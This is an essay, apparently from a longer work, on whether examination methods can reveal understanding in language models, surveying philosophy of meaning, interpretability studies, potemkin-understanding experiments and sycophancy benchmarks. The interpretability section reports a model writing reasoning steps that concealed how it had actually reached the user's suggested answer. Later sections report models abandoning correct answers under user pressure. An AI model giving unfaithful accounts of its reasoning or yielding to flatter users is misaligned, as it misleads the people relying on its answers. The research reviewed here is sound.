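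The story combines a prediction with a philosophical claim. The prediction has not held up for language models. Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, whose suggestions would not have saved anybody, but current models give sensible advice about bears. The islanders' chat contained very little about bears, whereas the web has a lot, including accounts by people who met one. But this doesn't refute the philosophical claim, because a model could give excellent advice while its word "bear" had no connection to any animal. (Many models now learn from images as well as text, so the argument applies to them less directly.)

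*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) collects several replies. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that speakers can inherit reference from their community. People can talk about the mathematician Peano without having met him because their community has a history of using his name. Models that learn from the community's writing may inherit reference in much the same way. Piantadosi and Hill, in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), reject the assumption that reference determines meaning. They think a concept's meaning comes largely from its role among other concepts. Nobody can directly perceive justice or a prime number, and text is full of information about how such concepts relate to each other.

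Neither reply persuades everyone. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) assumes that a word's public meaning fundamentally involves the things it applies to, which defenders of conceptual roles deny. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) points out that theories that place meaning in the mind usually concern conscious minds, so they don't transfer easily to a model.

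An examiner can leave much of this dispute open, because following an argument depends less on contact with its subject than naming a bear does. Nicholas Saunderson, who had been blind since infancy, lectured on Newton's optics at Cambridge in the early eighteenth century. He could not remember ever seeing a color, but he could follow and teach Newton's reasoning about how white light divides into colors. His case shows that a person can understand an argument well without the most obvious kind of experience of its subject. He still had four other senses, though, so it doesn't show that someone could do this with no experience at all.

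### Understanding as a grasp of what follows

The philosopher Robert Brandom explains meaning in terms of inference. On his view, as Allen (2026) summarizes it in *Elenchus*, a sentence's meaning is what it follows from, what follows from it and what it is incompatible with. Many philosophers instead explain a sentence's meaning by what would make it true, and then explain good inferences as the ones that preserve truth.

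Brandom illustrates this with a parrot trained to say "that's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as any person, but it does not treat "that's red" as ruling out "that's green", or as a reason to think the thing has a color, so Brandom denies that it has the concept. The parrot is nearly the opposite of the octopus, because its words are connected to the world but not to each other.

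Brandom's account suggests that an examiner should ask what supports a claim, what follows from it, and what it is incompatible with. Epicurus supported his second premise, that the dead feel nothing, by holding that the soul is made of atoms that scatter when the body dies. It follows from the premise that nobody can hurt a corpse. The premise is incompatible with the traditional belief that the wicked suffer in the underworld. An examinee who can repeat the premise but sees no conflict with punishment after death does not understand it.

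Many of these inferences depend on what the words mean, not on their logical form. "It is raining, so the streets will be wet" is a good inference, while "it is raining, so the streets will be dry" has the same form and is a bad one. New information can also undermine a good inference of this kind. It is reasonable to infer that a man whose house was burgled while he slept will be upset, until one learns that he died in the night. An examiner can therefore add one fact at a time and ask what still follows. Someone who has memorized only the conclusion will find it hard to tell which facts matter.

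Allen has built a dialogue system on these ideas. A human expert states which claims about a subject they accept and which they deny, and a language model looks for inconsistent combinations. The expert can withdraw a claim, refine it or reject the model's challenge. Allen leaves the final decision to the expert because the model may report a conflict where there isn't one.

In an examination the roles would be reversed. Suppose a model accepts that only what people feel can be bad for them and that the dead feel nothing, but also says that being dead is bad for the dead. The examiner can put the three claims together and ask whether all of them can be true. It is a good sign if the model answers that they can't, and a better one if it can explain what Epicurus would lose by giving up each of the first two.

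Even a model that did this well might not understand in Brandom's full sense. He thinks that people who assert something commit themselves to it, and owe others a reason for it or a retraction. A model probably doesn't owe anyone anything, since it may assert the opposite in its next conversation. Brandom also thinks that words get part of their content from the steps between seeing something and describing it, and between deciding and acting. A model that has learned only from text has never practiced those steps. But neither gap prevents it from working out what follows from Epicurus's premises.

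### Looking inside the model

If what matters is how a machine produces its answers, as Block argued, it makes sense to look inside the machine. Piantadosi and Hill also recommend this. They define a concept's role by the relations among internal states, so they think settling whether a model has meanings requires examining those relations, and that neither its training data nor the fact that it predicts words is enough to decide.

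Interpretability researchers try to trace how a model reaches an answer. A model turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises the lists over many layers. A single number rarely means much, because the model uses it for many unrelated purposes. Researchers therefore train a second network to re-express the numbers as a combination of features, each of which tends to be active for one recognizable thing, such as Texas. They then trace which features strengthened or weakened which others on the way to the answer. They test this account by suppressing a feature or substituting another and checking whether the answer changes as predicted.

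In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model of the time. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". That answer could have come from a stored association between Dallas and Austin, or from an inference that went through Texas. The trace showed the model using both at once. The word "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin", while a weaker route led directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so it had used an intermediate step that appeared in neither the question nor the answer.

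In another case, the model's written reasoning did not match what it had done. The researchers asked it to take the cosine of a large number, multiply it by five and round down, and mentioned that they had got 4 by hand. The model could not calculate the cosine. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that five times 0.8 was 4, so the answer was 4. According to the trace, it had started from the researchers' 4 and divided by five to find a cosine that would produce it. Someone who saw only the written steps would have thought it had worked forward to the answer.

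When an examiner asks a model how it reached an answer, the model's explanation is not a reliable report of what happened inside it. The explanation may still be a good argument, and the examiner can judge it as one. People are often wrong about how they reached their conclusions too, so the examiner should also be cautious with students' explanations.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) distinguishes three levels of understanding. At the lowest, a model forms a feature that connects the different ways one thing can appear, such as a city's name in several languages. At the second, it connects such features into facts about the world and keeps track of changes. At the highest, it relies on a principle that links facts instead of a collection of separate ones. One example is a small network that learned clock arithmetic, in which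 9 plus 5 makes 2. At first it memorized the sums in its training data. With further training it developed a general method that worked on sums it had never seen, and researchers could identify that method in its weights.

Beckmann and Queloz emphasize that a model often runs several mechanisms side by side. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, for example, one mechanism estimated the total while another worked out its last digit. They therefore think it is more useful to find out how models work than to ask whether models understand, yes or no, and they don't conclude that models understand as people do.

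Tracing a model's internal computation could strengthen an oral examination. Suppose a model says that the burglary harms the sleeper who later wakes but not the one who dies in his sleep. Researchers could look for features that represent whether the man will feel anything later and suppress them. If the model then gave the same answer in both cases, its original answers probably depended on the distinction that matters to Epicurus. If suppressing those features changed nothing, and the answers depended on the word "asleep" or on a remembered commentary, the examiner should give the answers much less credit.

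Nobody could trace every answer in an examination with the methods of 2025. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of work. The names of the features are the researchers' interpretations, so a feature labeled "will wake" may track something cruder. Outsiders also cannot trace a commercial model unless the company gives them access to its weights. For now, an examiner would have to ask most of the questions first, then choose one or two answers worth tracing.

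## Do tests made for people work on language models?

Adler's visitors questioned each student for half an hour, and Tyler's test of thinking had 290 questions. Both covered only a tiny part of what a student could get right or wrong. The examiners assumed that a student who answered well-chosen questions correctly would also have answered the ones they didn't ask correctly. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that this assumption is safe for people only because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. If language models misunderstand in other ways, a model could pass an examination that works well for people without understanding the subject.

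### Why a few questions are enough for people

English teachers usually define a haiku as three lines of five, seven and five syllables. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A teacher can expose the mistake with one question, without checking thousands of poems, because very few people have a rule that works for most haikus and fails for the rest.

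Mancoridis and colleagues define a keystone formally. Let *X* be the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function *f* that labels each string *x* in *X* as a valid use of the concept (1) or not (0). Let *c* be the correct interpretation, and let *H* be the set of interpretations that people might hold, including *c*. A keystone is a smallest set of strings *S* such that any *f* in *H* that agrees with *c* on everything in *S* must be *c* itself. A person who classifies every string in *S* correctly must therefore understand the concept.

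Epicurus's argument fits this scheme if each question is whether something is bad for a man, given Epicurus's premises. Suppose, for illustration, that people hold only the first two of the three interpretations in the table.

| Interpretation | He is dead | He has a painful illness | An enemy slanders him after his funeral | A thief robs him in a dreamless sleep, and he wakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
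| Correct | Not bad | Bad | Not bad | Bad |
| Human mistake: only what he feels at the time counts | Not bad | Bad | Not bad | Not bad |
| Stranger mistake | Not bad | Not bad | Not bad | Bad |

The first three questions can't separate the two human interpretations, but the robbery question can, so it is a keystone by itself. The third interpretation leads to the right answer about the robbery but the wrong one about the painful illness. It would be very odd for a person to see that the sleeper will suffer from his loss but not that a sick man suffers. An examinee who answered this way would have what Mancoridis and colleagues call potemkin understanding, after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

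The examiner could add the illness question, but that would catch only this mistake. Four yes-or-no questions allow 16 patterns of answers, 15 of them wrong. If a model might have any of those patterns, the examiner has to ask all four questions to rule out the wrong ones, because a small sample of the questions can't show how the model would answer the rest.

The main result follows from the definitions. If *M* is the set of interpretations that models might hold, keystones are a valid test for models if *M* is the same as *H*. (It would be enough if models had no misunderstandings that people lack.)

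A keystone is an ideal that real questions don't reach. Nobody who misunderstands the concept ever passes it, so its likelihood ratio is infinite. The standard for understanding is also very strict, since a person who gives one wrong verdict on a borderline poem doesn't count as understanding haiku. A looser version, in which people who misunderstand seldom pass, is enough for an examiner. But the looser version still relies on experience with people, and the examiner may not know how a model that misunderstands would answer.

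### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for potemkins, cases in which a model defines a concept correctly but can't use it. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time.

The models then did three kinds of task. In classification tasks, they decided whether an example was an instance of the concept. In generation tasks, they wrote an instance that met extra conditions, such as being about friendship, using dialogue and including the word "gravity". In editing tasks, they changed an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one, such as by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

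After giving a correct definition, the models failed at a rate of 0.40 in generating and 0.40 in editing. The reported rate for classifying was 0.55, but the models got about 28% of the classifications wrong. The researchers doubled the error rate for this task so that guessing, which gets half of the examples wrong, would score 1.

In the best-known example, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked about the result, it recognized that the words didn't rhyme. The researchers say no human would give this combination of answers.

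Some of the other failures may have had little to do with the concepts. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every time it had to generate an example from game theory. One task was to write a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and a set number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Many people who understand the idea would need a few attempts and some scratch paper. When classifying examples, the models did worst on psychological biases. The answer key there was a majority vote of three psychologists on whether Reddit posters showed a particular bias, and experts could reasonably disagree about that. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when it generated or edited examples of biases.

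The rates therefore probably overstate how often the models failed to understand a concept they had defined, though the rhyme is hard to explain away.

Mancoridis and colleagues also tried a larger keystone, which required a model to define the concept and classify several examples correctly before they tested it on ten more. This brought only modest improvements, so adding a few more questions of the same kind did not make the test trustworthy.

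### Models that disagree with themselves

A model that misuses a concept may have a consistent but mistaken interpretation, like the person who gives haikus an extra syllable, or it may have no stable interpretation. To find out which, the researchers asked nine models to produce examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked the same model, in a separate query, whether each one was an example. On average, the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time, a score of 0.22 on a scale where 1 means random answers. GPT-4o did so about a third of the time, and o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, less than 2%.

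A model that gives two verdicts on the same poem doesn't have an interpretation in the formal sense, because an interpretation is a function and gives each string one value. Inconsistency is worse for an examiner than a consistent mistake. An examiner who discovers that a student counts eight syllables can predict the student's other answers, but can't predict the answers of an examinee whose rule changes between questions.

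The researchers then generalized the procedure. When a model answered a question from the MMLU benchmark correctly, they had it write five related questions, answer them and grade its answers. It also graded versions of the answers in which it had tried to plant a subtle error. The grades differed from the expected ones 31% of the time. In one case, Claude correctly said that two people were third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, and then rejected its own answer.

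Mancoridis and colleagues call this rate a lower bound because the procedure doesn't count cases where a model approves its own wrong answer. But the lower bound is on mistakes of every kind, so a careless slip in grading counts as much as a failure to understand what a cousin is.

### Students do it too

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also recite definitions they can't use, and that the researchers tested no people for comparison. Its author also accuses the researchers of inflating their numbers by doubling them. That warning is fair for the classification figure, but the post also halves the rates for generating and editing, which the researchers had not doubled. The author still thinks people would probably fail less than 20 to 30% of the time.

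Adler had met plenty of students who could repeat a maxim but not give an example of it. Similarly, studies of physics and engineering students found lasting misconceptions that scores for correct answers had hidden, according to *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025). Researchers developed concept inventories to find these misconceptions, using multiple-choice questions in which the wrong answer a student picks reveals the misconception. Mancoridis and colleagues themselves accept that a teacher might not trust a student who has defined the quadratic formula until the student has applied it a few times.

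So even in people, a correct definition is often poor evidence of understanding. This weakens the experiment more than the framework. The seven models often failed to use concepts they had defined, but the experiment had no human comparison group, so it can't show that the gap between defining and using a concept was larger in the models than in students. The framework depends on whether models make the same mistakes as people.

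### Do models make human mistakes?

Tests made for people work on language models to some extent. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, collected 3,202 multiple-choice questions with records of students' answers and gave them to open Llama and Qwen models that are now old. When a model answered wrongly, it chose the students' most common wrong answer between about 51% and 59% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random picks among them would have matched about 33% of the time.

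Newer models followed students' mistakes less closely on a physics test they could not have seen before. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) asked 21 questions about relative motion that were not yet online, 30 times each. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97%, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and GPT-5.2 73%, compared with 62% for 267 first-year physics students. GPT-5.2 scored 73% with its reasoning mode off and about 85% with it on.

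GPT-5.2 got 11 of the questions wrong at least once. Its most common wrong answer matched the students' on only four of these, which it rarely missed, and differed on the other seven, which it missed more often.

One question was about how fast a drone crossing a river would seem to someone on a passing boat. About 85% of the students got it right, but GPT-5.2 got it wrong all 30 times. It misread the angle of the drone's path in the diagram, though it applied the physics correctly. On another question, the English translation used the word "comoving", which suggests Einstein's relativity to a physicist. GPT-5.2 chose the wrong answer 97% of the time, but when the researchers changed the word to "attached", it was right 80% of the time. The students, who took the test in Italian, had little trouble with this question.

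These two cases show that tests made for people can also make a model look worse than it is. If a student had failed the drone question, a teacher would reasonably have concluded that the student didn't understand relative velocity.

Tufino and colleagues mention earlier work in which a chatbot's wrong answers to a famous physics test, public for decades, did resemble students' misconceptions. Perhaps models repeat human mistakes that appear in their training data and make their own mistakes on unfamiliar material. If so, a model has probably learned the usual student misreadings of Plato, and questions that reveal those misreadings in students may also reveal them in the model. But the examiner can't assume that the model has no other misreadings.

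Models are also poor at judging what people find hard. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) compared difficulty estimates from more than 20 models with students' results and found that the estimates tended to match one another rather than the results. An examiner therefore may not be able to rely on a model to write questions that a weak student would get wrong.

*Position* (2025) concludes that researchers should stop using human tests on AI and develop tests specifically for it. In principle, an examiner could list one model's mistakes and build keystones around them. GPT-5.2's mistake about the drone, for example, was completely consistent. But less than four months after releasing the version of Gemini 3 Pro that Tufino and colleagues tested, Google withdrew it, so such a list might be out of date before anyone finished it.

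### How far the gap has closed

There seems to be no published rerun of the 2025 experiment on the leading models of late 2026. The closest study is a sequel on self-contradiction, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), which tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts. The models classified their own valid examples as valid 94% of the time and their own deliberate non-examples as invalid 83% of the time. On average, they contradicted themselves about 11 or 12% of the time, almost the same as in 2025.

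GPT-4o contradicted itself about a third of the time in the first study but did almost perfectly on several of these tests. Most of that change must come from the tests, which used different concepts and prompts. The two averages therefore aren't comparable, and they don't show that nothing had improved.

The models did much worse at detecting gaps in reasoning. Mancoridis and Hitzig asked each model to answer a question correctly but leave out a step needed to justify the answer, then asked the same model whether the reasoning was incomplete. The models answered yes only 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Some of the answers may not have had a gap, so this doesn't prove that the models couldn't detect one. Still, finding missing premises is a large part of understanding an argument, and an examiner should test it directly.

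Self-agreement was a poor sign of reliability. The more consistent models repeated more medical mistakes that doctors had identified, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' scores on medical exam questions. This pattern appeared across the few models tested, but not across concepts within a single model. The consistent answer in every yes-or-no test was yes, so a model that always said yes would have looked perfectly consistent. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate consistency from a habit of saying yes.

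Other recent work finds that at least some models still have a gap between knowing something and using it. *KLEAR* (2026) uses sets of questions in Korean that require the same knowledge but make it increasingly hard to apply. Among three Korean models, failures to apply knowledge made up 37% of all failures on the easiest level and 77% on the hardest. When eight models were given the knowledge they needed, they got between 63% and 94% right on the hardest level, and all eight improved further when they were also told how to apply it.

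*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) finds a similar gap in reasoning about what other people know. For example, a model might correctly answer that a shopper doesn't know the milk is sour, then predict that she will put it back. The size of the gap varied widely by model and task, and extra help in the prompt or further training closed part of it. Some models apparently had the knowledge but didn't use it without help in the prompt.

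Language models can misjudge even definitions. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, showed five models definitions from an international standard and subtly falsified copies of them. Most of the models caught the false definitions but also rejected many of the true ones. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, often accepted definitions after noticing problems with them. Some of the rejections were reasonable. For example, the standard defines a hyperparameter as a variable that sets the structure of a neural network and how it is trained, and a careful reader could object that other kinds of model have hyperparameters too.

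The computer-checked proofs of 2026 are evidence on the other side. A long proof uses definitions at almost every step, so the strongest systems can apply the definitions they give in at least some of the hardest mathematics. Nobody has shown whether the same systems are as dependable with a concept from Locke or Aristotle, where no checker can catch a bad step while they work.

### What a seminar examiner should ask

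A rough calculation from the 2025 figures suggests that a correct definition was weak evidence that a model could use the concept. Suppose the models could use half of the concepts and defined all of those correctly. To reach 94.2% overall, they must also have defined about 88.4% of the other half correctly. The likelihood ratio of a correct definition is then 1 divided by 0.884, or about 1.13, which would raise an examiner's estimate that a model can use the concept from 50% to 53%. *CORE* (2025) likewise found that when a model failed a mathematics exercise, it could usually still recite the concept that the exercise tested.

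Asking a model to restate a philosophical thesis is much like asking it to define a concept. If it restates Epicurus's thesis well, the examiner learns very little. Most of the marks should therefore depend on questions that make the model use the argument, as Hills's test of a similar case does.

The three tasks from the experiment adapt easily. Suppose a storm destroys the orchard that a sailor planted, and he dies at sea years later without hearing about it. The examiner can ask whether the loss was bad for him on Epicurus's premises (it wasn't, since he never felt it). For an editing task, the examiner can ask for one change that would reverse the verdict, such as a letter reaching his ship with the news. For a generating task, the examiner can ask for a new case that most people would call a misfortune and Epicurus would not. Adler's request for an instance was a generating task.

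An examiner should use all three, since asking more classifying questions helped so little in 2025. If the model gets the sailor case wrong, the examiner should reword it and try again in a fresh conversation before counting a failure, because the error may have come from a word like "comoving" that no student would have noticed.

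## What follow-up questions and challenges reveal about a model

An examiner can start a fresh conversation to test whether a model's answer holds up when the question is reworded, or stay in the same conversation and ask about the answer itself. Adler and Turing both expected memorized phrases to fail under this second kind of questioning. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026), which describes a new oral exam system at New York University, expresses the same expectation about students. It says that a student who can reason through a follow-up and defend a decision has shown understanding "in a way no artifact can fake".

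Researchers have tested parts of this claim on language models. Follow-up questions can reveal differences between models that perform similarly on fixed questions. Challenges are harder to interpret, because a model may abandon a good answer to agree with the person challenging it.

### Interviewing a model

In *LLM-as-an-Interviewer*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) had one language model, usually GPT-4o, examine others. The interviewer first altered a benchmark question so that a model that had memorized the original could not just repeat the answer. All the models got the same altered question. If a reply contained a mistake, the interviewer gave feedback that pointed toward it without revealing the answer, and the model tried again. The interviewer then asked follow-up questions. In mathematics it asked about the reasoning, such as how the model had worked out someone's rate of water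 consumption per mile. In science it asked for facts that the first answer had left out.

The table gives the percentage of problems that six models solved from MATH, a mathematics benchmark.

| Model | Original question | Altered question | After two rounds of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.3 | 44.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7b | 45.4 | 30.3 | 48.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70b | 39.8 | 25.4 | 55.2 |
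| Llama-3.1-8b | 22.2 | 12.8 | 30.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.2 | 8.2 | 34.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7b | 14.0 | 8.8 | 34.8 |

Altering the questions lowered every model's score but hardly changed the ranking. Some of the drop came from stricter marking, since the interviewer graded the reasoning as well as the final answer. Feedback changed the ranking more, with Llama-3.1-70b overtaking Qwen, a model specialized for mathematics, and Llama-3.1-8b falling from fourth to last.

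When a model corrects itself after a hint, it is hard to tell whether it understood the hint or only learned that its first answer was wrong and tried something else. An examiner could distinguish these by sometimes saying only that the answer is wrong, instead of giving a hint.

The follow-ups on science questions are better evidence for the conversational method, because they revealed a difference between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 that the original questions had missed. On the original questions, the two models scored almost the same for the accuracy of what they wrote, at 98.9% and 98.6%. When their first answers to the altered questions were good, GPT-4o got 93% of the follow-ups right and GPT-3.5 only 73%.

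A harder first question might have revealed the same thing as the follow-ups. The interviewer also wrote different follow-ups for each model, so GPT-3.5 may have faced harder ones. Kim and colleagues say they meant the follow-ups to give insight into a model's behavior more than to compare accuracy. Giving each model some follow-ups written for another would test whether tailoring matters. If those worked just as well, the examiner would need to ask more questions but wouldn't need to hold a conversation.

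### Models that had seen the test

Two groups of researchers deliberately trained models on test questions to see whether an interview would expose them. Kim and colleagues did this with two small open models, OLMoE and Zephyr. The contaminated versions averaged 69% and 42% on the original MATH questions, while versions that had not seen the test averaged 8%. When they altered the questions, the contaminated versions fell to 12% and 11%. This large drop came from altering the questions, so a written test with reworded questions would have caught these models without any follow-ups.

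In *KIEval* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), one model questions the candidate for up to five rounds, starting from a benchmark question and the candidate's answer to it. Another model scores each reply for accuracy, logic, relevance, coherence and conciseness. It gives more weight to the early rounds and can end the conversation if a reply is too poor to continue. GPT-4 served as both questioner and scorer.

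Researchers trained three versions of Llama 2 7B and found that their benchmark scores ranked them in the opposite order from their scores in conversation. The version trained without the test data scored 52.8% on the benchmark and 66.3 out of 100 in conversation. The version trained on the test answers during post-training scored 69.8% and 56.1, and the version trained on them during pre-training scored 76.8% and 51.2.

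The models trained on test answers seemed like Adler's student who has the phrases by heart but can't discuss them. However, they also wandered off topic and repeated themselves. The worst of them scored 11 points lower than the uncontaminated model on accuracy, 19 lower on relevance and 22 lower on conciseness. Training on test answers had probably damaged their ability to hold any conversation. A current model trained on hundreds of essays about Plato has also had a lot of training in conversation, so it is unlikely to show these faults even if it doesn't understand the arguments.

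Yu and colleagues also found a suspicious gap between the benchmark and conversation scores of Yi-6B, a small Chinese model they had not trained. It had the highest average benchmark accuracy of the seven models they compared, at 75.4% to GPT-3.5's 72.1%, but in conversation it scored 74.3 to GPT-3.5's 92.1 and came fourth. They suspected contamination but could not confirm it, and Yi-6B may just have been better at short answers than at long discussions.

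### Conversation as a skill of its own

A model can do worse in conversation for reasons unrelated to the subject. *TurnWise* (2026) measures this by comparing a model's reply within a conversation to its reply to an equivalent single prompt. If the conversational reply wins less than half the time, the conversation has made the model worse. The paper's results suggest that ability in conversation is partly separate from ability on single prompts.

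*Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2026) reports a similar gap in medical diagnosis. The models diagnosed cases either from a complete description or by questioning a simulated patient. Their success rate fell by about 20% on average when they had to ask questions, and even GPT-5 did substantially worse. GPT-5-mini beat DeepSeek-v3.2 and GLM-4.6 with complete descriptions but did worse than both when questioning the patient. The models that dropped most also tended to collect less of the relevant information. This weakness would matter less in an oral exam, where the examiner asks the questions.

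Other weaknesses, such as self-contradiction, matter more in an oral exam. In *Multi-Turn Puzzles*, Badola, Simon and colleagues (2025) had models choose a secret word and answer up to twenty yes-or-no questions about it without contradicting themselves. Gemini 2.0 Pro managed this in 95.5% of games and the cheaper Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite in 82.5%. An examiner could test a model's grasp of an argument in much the same way, asking about the argument's consequences one at a time and checking that the answers are consistent. If they aren't, the examiner should present the conflicting claims together in a fresh conversation. A model that resolves the conflict there may only have lost track of its earlier answers.

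### Challenging a sound answer

An examiner can also attack an answer, as Hutchins did when McElroy's class had to defend free speech against him. An examinee who understands an argument should be able to say what is wrong with a bad objection to it. Sycophancy, a language model's tendency to give up or bend its answer to agree with the person it is talking to, interferes with this test. Earlier research traced it partly to post-training, because people tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs.

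SYCON-Bench measures how long a model keeps its position when a user disagrees. Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, tested 17 models in five-turn conversations. In the debate part, they assigned each model a side on one of 100 topics. The user then sent the same message four times, saying "I do not agree with your argument" and asking for the model's thoughts. The message gave no reasons for the disagreement, so the model had nothing to learn from it.

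The main score is the average turn at which a model abandons its side, with a maximum of 5. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.83 and changed sides an average of 2.63 times per conversation. GPT-4o scored 4.67, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 4.47 and o3-mini 4.97. In another part, users asked questions that rested on a false belief and then defended the belief with growing confidence and personal anecdotes. No model did well on this part, where the best score was DeepSeek-R1's 3.21.

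Two further results suggest that lack of knowledge was not what made the smaller models give in. Before post-training, Llama-3.1-8B kept its position after the user's first objection 94% of the time, and afterward only 45%. For Qwen2.5-7B the figure fell from 71% to 15%. Larger models showed no such drop. The researchers also told models to reason as someone called Andrew, and Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 0.83 to 4.02, even though the new name gave it no information about the topics.

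Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, gave models real arguments to assess. They collected multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed, chosen so that the first model was right about half the time. They then showed the first model the second model's reasoning, either in conversation as a user's rebuttal of its answer, or side by side with its own answer so that it could choose between the two.

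Seven of the eight models were more likely to switch answers when they met a rebuttal in conversation than when they judged the same two answers side by side. GPT-4.1 gave up 23.5% of its right answers in conversation and 13.4% in the side-by-side comparison. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 80.3% and 43.4%.

The tone of a challenge affected the models' answers at least as much as its reasoning did. When the user just said "The answer should be" followed by a different option, the models switched 84.5% of the time, compared with 56.1% when the user gave a rebuttal with full reasoning. When the user formally asked them to assess the other answer, again without reasoning, they switched only 24.1% of the time. The models may have treated the blunt sentence as an instruction, which would make switching somewhat more reasonable.

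### Repeated challenges and newer models

Models that reason at length before answering usually resist challenges better, though not always. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) gave nine such models 700 multiple-choice questions. Whenever a model answered correctly, they sent it eight challenges in random order, none of which contained an argument. The challenges included asking if the model was sure, insulting it, claiming to be an expert, saying that most people disagreed, and suggesting a wrong answer.

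GPT-5.1 answered 578 questions correctly at first and, when challenged, changed its answer at least once on 33 of them (6%). Claude 4.5 had the highest initial score of the nine models, with 664 correct answers, but changed its answer at least once on 347 of them (52%). In about nine in ten of those cases it returned to the right answer at least once, though it often changed again. Suggesting a specific wrong answer was the most or second most effective challenge against every model, and claiming expertise was the least effective against most.

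Li and colleagues attribute half of the failures to self-doubt or social conformity. These labels explain less than they seem to, because they depend largely on which message the user sent. For example, "self-doubt" includes cases where a model gave way after the user simply expressed doubt.

Some newer models hardly give way. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 200 engineering problems about trusses, which are frameworks of bars like those in some bridges. Each model first solved the problems itself, then saw a student's correct solution with a message from the student insisting that the solution was wrong and asking where the mistake was.

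Gemini 4 Argon confirmed the correct solutions 98.5% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 96.5% and Claude Fable 5.1 92.5%. Other models did much worse. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 95.5% of the problems, second only to GPT-6 Astra, but confirmed 78% of the correct solutions and dropped to seventh place.

Apostolakis and colleagues then counted only the problems that each model had solved. Gemini 4 Argon rejected correct solutions to 1.6% of these problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash to 50%. Inability to solve the problems can't explain these rejections.

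Deference may not explain every case in which a model found fault with correct work. The researchers did not ask a neutral question about the same work, so some models may have been too ready to find fault even without pressure from the student. The student also said that a professor and the textbook's answer key disagreed with the solution. An answer key is usually right, so a model had some reason to suspect a mistake, though it could have checked the steps to find out.

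### What giving way shows

A person who sees why the burgled sleeper differs from a dead man has an answer ready and should use it when somebody says "I disagree". But dropping a sound argument at that point doesn't prove that someone never understood it. Students also give way to teachers they think are wrong, and language models are trained much more than students to be agreeable.

The evidence suggests that models often yield out of deference, at least when the user gives no argument. Claude 4.5 gave way the most of the nine models even though it got the most questions right, so giving way is a poor measure of understanding. Uncertainty can't explain all of the yielding either, because Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, found that the small model Qwen3-4B gave up 11% of the right answers to which it had assigned a probability of at least 90%.

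Still, models gave up right answers less often than wrong ones in every condition that Kim and Khashabi tried. When told bluntly "The answer should be", they gave up 75.7% of right answers and 92.9% of wrong ones. An examiner who thought a first answer equally likely to be right or wrong should therefore raise the probability that it was right to 77% if the model held firm, but lower it only to 45% if the model gave way.

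Holding firm is good evidence only if the model sometimes gives way, because a model that never changes its answer will hold firm whether it is right or wrong. Lee tried to suppress yielding in Qwen3-4B by adjusting its internal activity during the conversation. With the strongest adjustment, the share of right answers the model abandoned fell from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%.

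*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) found that models trained only to resist persuasion became much worse at accepting correct answers from someone else. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model to withstand pressure when checking facts. It gave up right answers 33 percentage points less often, which would be a large improvement on a test that counted only those errors. But it also became about 50 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when the user supplied good evidence.

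Even "Are you sure?" can help a model correct itself if it has enough tokens to reason before answering. When Lee limited Qwen3-4B's replies to 96 tokens, it corrected 12% of its wrong answers after being challenged. With 1,024 tokens it corrected 43%, while the share of right answers it gave up rose only from 8% to 14%. An examiner who demands a short reply may therefore wrongly conclude that a model doesn't understand.

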